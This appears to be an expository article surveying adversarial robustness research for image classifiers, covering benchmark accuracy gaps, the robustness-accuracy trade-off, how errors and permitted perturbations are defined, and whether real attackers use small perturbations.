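*VanillaBench* collected the scores of 186 RobustBench networks in July 2026. The table's last two columns give the average difference in clean accuracy from an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture and from the best ordinary network of any kind.

| Images and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap, similar architecture | Gap, best ordinary network |
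|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −17.9 |

These averages cover networks from 2018 to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' best network with an added operation called MeanSparse.

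That 75.28% is too high. By April 2026, RobustBench also listed the result of an attack that replaces the gradient of the MeanSparse operation with an approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did with earlier defences. The attack lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. Robust accuracy also fell from 72.08% to 68.94% for another CIFAR-10 network and from 44.78% to 42.25% for a network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, and both corrected scores are lower than those of the same networks without MeanSparse.

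Bartoldson and colleagues' network therefore leads the CIFAR-10 list, but Wu and colleagues' transformer, which is not listed, scores higher, at 74.97%. On CIFAR-100, their transformer reached 44.07%, with a clean accuracy of 82.5%. On ImageNet, the best entry in *VanillaBench* is another MeanSparse network, at 62.1%, well below the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reported.

### The gap in clean accuracy

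The apparent loss of accuracy from adversarial training depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. On ImageNet, the best ordinary network in *VanillaBench* labels 91.0% of images correctly and the median one 82.6%. The average robust network is 17.9 percentage points behind the best and 9.5 behind the median. Much of the gap with the best comes from newer architectures and often far more training data, rather than from robustness.

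Comparing networks of the same architecture removes part of this difference, but *VanillaBench* found no published result for the exact architecture of about half the networks and used a related one instead. Excluding those networks, the average gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 in L∞, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 in L2, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Even comparing networks with the same architecture does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The robust network may have been trained on 50 million generated images, and the ordinary one on the original 50,000. The extra images might have improved the ordinary network too, in which case the gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The gap also depends on how the ordinary network was trained. One adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.4%, which is 3.6 points below the ordinary version in *VanillaBench*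 but only 2.3 points below the one on RobustBench.

Newer robust networks lose less accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* average 93.7% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network scores 83.9% on clean images, above the median ordinary network but seven points below the best.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

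In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy, and neither more data nor better training methods can eliminate that loss.

Each input in their example has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, which matches the label with a fixed probability, say 95%. It also has d faint features, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount η towards the sign of the label. If η is 3/√d, a single faint feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η can reverse every shift. This change is too small to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still 95% accurate under attack.

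No other classifier can avoid the problem. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, so the classifier is wrong on at most a fifth of those. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is correct and reverse the shifts of its faint features. The result looks the same as a clean input from the other class with a misleading strong feature, and the classifier assigns at least four fifths of such inputs to the other class. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of these attacked inputs, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. The argument holds for any network and any amount of training data, but it doesn't show that photographs resemble this example.

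Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on standard image datasets. They found that even the closest images of different classes were more than twice the perturbation budget apart in L∞ distance. Balls with the budget as their radius therefore don't overlap if they surround images of different classes, and a function that gives each ball the label of its central image is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues' strips have no such gaps between classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

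Their result shows that a suitable function exists for those images, but not that a network can learn it from the training set or that it would label new images correctly. A gap between sampled images also doesn't rule out the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described. If their example has 3,072 faint features, two inputs from different classes practically always differ by more than 3 in at least one of them, while twice the budget is only 0.22. Any realistic sample would therefore pass the separation test by a wide margin, even though the trade-off provably exists.

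Results from trained networks suggest that much of the present gap is avoidable. Better generated data has raised both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, has 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the most robust single network on that list. The combination therefore gains almost eight points on clean images and loses less than one under attack. *Generalist++* (2025) improved an ImageNet network's accuracy by 1.5 points on clean images and 0.9 under attack, compared with standard adversarial training. Robustness may still require a smaller loss of clean accuracy, because none of these networks matches the best ordinary ones on clean images.

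### Training against one norm

Most adversarial training uses L∞ perturbations, and the resulting robustness carries over only partly to other norms. For example, if a network is trained with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the training perturbations change each pixel value by at most 8/255, while an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single pixel value to change by 0.5.

Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained only against L∞ perturbations. The table shows robust accuracy in three norms.

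| Network | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network, tested on larger images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest transformer | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The largest transformer is the most robust in all three norms, so training on a larger scale also helped against perturbations absent from its training. But image size also affects the scores. In the two ConvNeXt-L rows, testing the same network on 320 × 320 images instead of 224 × 224 raised its L1 score by almost 12 points and its L∞ score by less than 2. A larger image has more pixels, so a fixed L1 or L2 budget allows less change per pixel, while a fixed L∞ budget allows the same change per pixel. The last stage of the transformer's training used 336 × 336 images, so the ConvNeXt-L row for 320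 × 320 images is the fairer comparison. The transformer leads it by about 14 points in L2 and 13 in L1.

The low L1 scores fit a warning from Scionis and colleagues that a network robust to changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against sparse changes, which are concentrated in a few pixels. They also point out that existing benchmarks do not cover sparse changes, so a network can lead a public ranking without being tested on them.

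## What small-perturbation tests leave out

Robust accuracy depends on the assumption that every image within the perturbation budget has the same correct label as the original. Tests rarely check this, and people who have looked at the altered images have sometimes disagreed with the assigned labels. Even where the assumption holds, robust accuracy covers only inputs close to the test images, and a real attacker may be free to use others.

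### Three definitions of an error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compared three definitions of a successful attack. The table applies them to the earlier example on a line, where the correct label changes at 0.5. Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f is the classifier and c gives the correct label.

| Definition | x′ is an error if | Boundary at 0.52, budget 0.05 | Boundary at 0.52, budget 0.005 | Boundary at 0.50, budget 0.05 |
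|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 12% | 3% | 0% |

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. With a budget of 0.005, the prediction can change only for points very close to 0.52, so the prediction-change definition misses most of the points between 0.5 and 0.52, which the classifier already gets wrong. The corrupted-instance definition, which robust accuracy uses, includes all of them. The error-region definition also includes points just below 0.5, which can move into that range.

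All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every original input and no permitted change alters the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because a perfect classifier has no errors under it, as the last column shows. But using this definition requires knowing the correct label of every changed input.

Different definitions of robustness can give very different results for the same classifier. Suppose inputs are lists of random bits, and the correct answer is "yes" if two particular bits are both 1. A classifier answers "yes" only if those two bits and 98 others are all 1. Changing its prediction takes an average of 50 bit changes, according to a formula that Diochnos and colleagues derive, so it looks very robust. But for nearly every input, at most two changes are enough to cause an error, because setting the two relevant bits to 1 makes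 the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

### When the correct label changes within the budget

A small change can alter what an image shows without altering the classifier's prediction. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes to MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, they found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within the allowed perturbation size. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

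| Change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A small change to an image of a digit can make people read it as another digit, even if the dataset's digits of different classes are all much farther apart. An L∞ budget of 0.3 had looked too small to do this because the closest digits of different classes that Goodfellow compared were 0.76 apart, but that comparison covered only digits in the dataset.

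One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of test images correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people now read as a different digit.

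Networks that were more robust to small perturbations tended to agree with people less. Among the automatically altered digits whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% and an adversarially trained one on none, although this comparison covers only about 21 images. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing L∞ budgets, agreement fell as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended one did.

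A network can ignore changes that alter which digit a person sees and still score well on MNIST, because the dataset contains only tidy, centred digits. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and this cue survives L∞ changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training images improved the network's agreement with people, but it still agreed with them less often than the undefended network did.

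A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification itself. Under a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer to each other than to images of any other class, so we could label every image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Research cited in *SCOOTER* (2025) shows that existing measures of perceived similarity do not always match what people see. *SCOOTER* sets out a procedure for having people check altered images instead.

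The evidence on photographs is more mixed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. A random perturbation of the same length was imperceptible. But 19 is almost ten times the L2 budget of 2 in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, so the example does not show that labels change within the usual budgets.

On CIFAR-10, attacks within the standard L∞ budget of 8/255 seem to change the correct label of some images. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each image. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (28%) were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

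Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. This correction can only raise the score, because the team did not check the attacked images scored as correct. Some of those may also show a different class, so the network may be getting credit for labels that people would reject. There were only a few raters, and most were members of the research team.

### Redrawing the permitted region

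Suppose two data points of different classes are 1 apart and the perturbation budget is also 1. Each point then lies in the region of permitted changes around the other and counts as an adversarial example for it, so a classifier that labels both correctly fails the usual test. In *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) proposed a way to stop these regions from overlapping.

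Kim and colleagues limit the permitted region around each data point to the part of the ball inside that point's Voronoi cell, which contains everything closer to it than to any other data point. In the example, each region stops halfway between the two points. Regions around different data points never overlap, however large the budget, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the dataset. If the budget is less than half the smallest distance between data points, the new test is the same as the usual one.

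If the test sets no limit on the size of a change, the most robust classifier gives every input the label of its nearest data point. The test is therefore only as good as the way it measures distance. The photograph in which a pineapple replaced the goldfinch is probably still closer, pixel by pixel, to the original than to any other photograph in the dataset, so its correct label under this test would still be goldfinch.

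The result also depends on the number of data points. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs on the line from 0 to 1, each cell extends only 0.0005 to either side of its input, so an attacker could hardly move any input. Adding data points can therefore make the same classifier look more robust. Kim and colleagues define their measure only for a fixed dataset and leave aside how well a classifier handles new inputs.

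### Robust networks compared with people

Adversarial training directly controls a network's predictions only near the training images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well robust ImageNet networks agree with people on images further away.

Researchers searched for inputs to the image generator BigGAN that produced pictures one robust network assigned to one class and another network to a different class, both with high probability. Using four networks and eight classes, they made 1,008 such images. These were not small perturbations of existing photographs, so the results do not contradict the networks' robust accuracy.

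Sixty people each sorted a share of the images into the two classes, with ten people judging each image. On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices. The majority judgment of the other people who saw the same image matched 85.0% to 86.8% of those choices. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only about half the time.

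The figures are near 50% partly because of the design. The two networks in each pair gave opposite answers for every image, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. One network could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks that had no part in creating the images. These networks matched between 60.7% and 73.2% of people's choices. On average, a network agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more. All the images had been chosen because robust networks classified them differently, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs.

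Adversarial training may still bring networks closer to human vision in some respects. In earlier experiments by Golan and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with the robust network's classification when it differed from an ordinary network's.

### Whether attackers need small changes

Many papers on defences describe small perturbations as a security threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and did not find a compelling one. They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

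| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No compelling example found |
| The content of a given input | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An innocent appearance | Fooling a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| A message or function | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

An attacker streaming a pirated match, for example, has no reason to keep the change small, because viewers will put up with a cropped picture.

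Physical attacks often have simpler alternatives too. The changes that Evtimov and colleagues made to stop signs to fool a classifier were easy to see, and making them took more skill than covering a sign with a bag or knocking it over. Removing a sign also works in any light and from any angle, which an altered pattern may not. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could use a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate, which would also prevent a person checking the pictures from reading it.

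An attacker who can choose from many ordinary inputs may not need to change any of them, and can instead submit them until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 87% makes misclassified ordinary inputs more than twice as common.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network without limiting the size of the change. Altering only the background around each digit reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, although the digits were still readable. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, typically within six attempts. Defences against many kinds of change have not solved the problem. In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite a comparison in which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy under the worst attack. They argue that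 developers should plan to update defences quickly when new attacks appear.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He wrote that security depends less on how many errors exist than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method, for example, lets an attacker reach, every time, a set of inputs so small that random sampling would never hit it.

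Goodfellow therefore wanted researchers to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often attackers are present. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs by *a* percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by *b* points. The defence improves overall accuracy if attacks make up more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the inputs. If the defended network has a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 46%, compared with 95% and 0% for an ordinary network, the threshold is 8/54, or about 15%.

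The small-perturbation test is also a useful measure of worst-case error, whether or not real attackers follow its rules, and it is precise enough for researchers to compare results. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a network that fails at 8/255 is also vulnerable to less restricted attackers with the same access. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a network can resist those attackers. Goodfellow had hoped that solutions to this simple problem would carry over to others, but Gilmer and colleagues noted that the best ones mostly had not. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still called it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that keep the label.

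### What attackers do

Evidence from deployed systems mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group of academic and industry researchers, conclude in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that attackers tend to use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Such attacks could be hard to recognise, so the lack of evidence does not prove that nobody has tried.

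In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 451,000 real phishing pages and tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. They then examined 6,000 pages that had escaped detection, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, obvious differences, such as a missing logo or one with a different colour or added text, accounted for between 35.1% and 76.0% of the failures.

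Some differences were not deliberate. Outdated logos caused up to 19.4% of one detector's failures, perhaps because its reference collection did not include them. The remaining pages had logos that looked like the real ones. Many of these scored just below the detector's similarity threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may have made subtle changes on purpose, but ordinary differences between copies could produce the same scores. The sample also contains only pages that escaped detection, so it does not show how often attackers try each tactic.

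### Beyond image classifiers

The test is easy to apply to the image input of a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about pictures. The image is still a list of pixel values, so researchers can use the same norms and budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. At 8/255, the changes averaged 0.067 on a standard measure of perceived difference, compared with 0.074 for trimming two pixels from the image and resizing it. A minority of the changes were visible on close inspection.

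In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people tried to pick out the altered images from a mix of altered and unaltered ones. They identified 42% of the altered images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also mistook more unaltered images for altered ones at the smaller budget, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses.

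Errors are harder to define for models that describe pictures in sentences than for classifiers. A classifier's label either matches the correct one or does not, but many different sentences can correctly describe the same picture. A test of these models therefore needs a rule for deciding when a changed description is wrong.

For text, it is also hard to define which inputs are close, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixel values can. Counting changed words doesn't solve this. Adding "never" to "I would recommend this film" reverses its meaning, while "Go and see it" keeps the meaning with entirely different words. Tramèr and colleagues point to work by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. A limit on the number of edits would treat many of those documents as close to the originals, even though their correct labels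 had changed.
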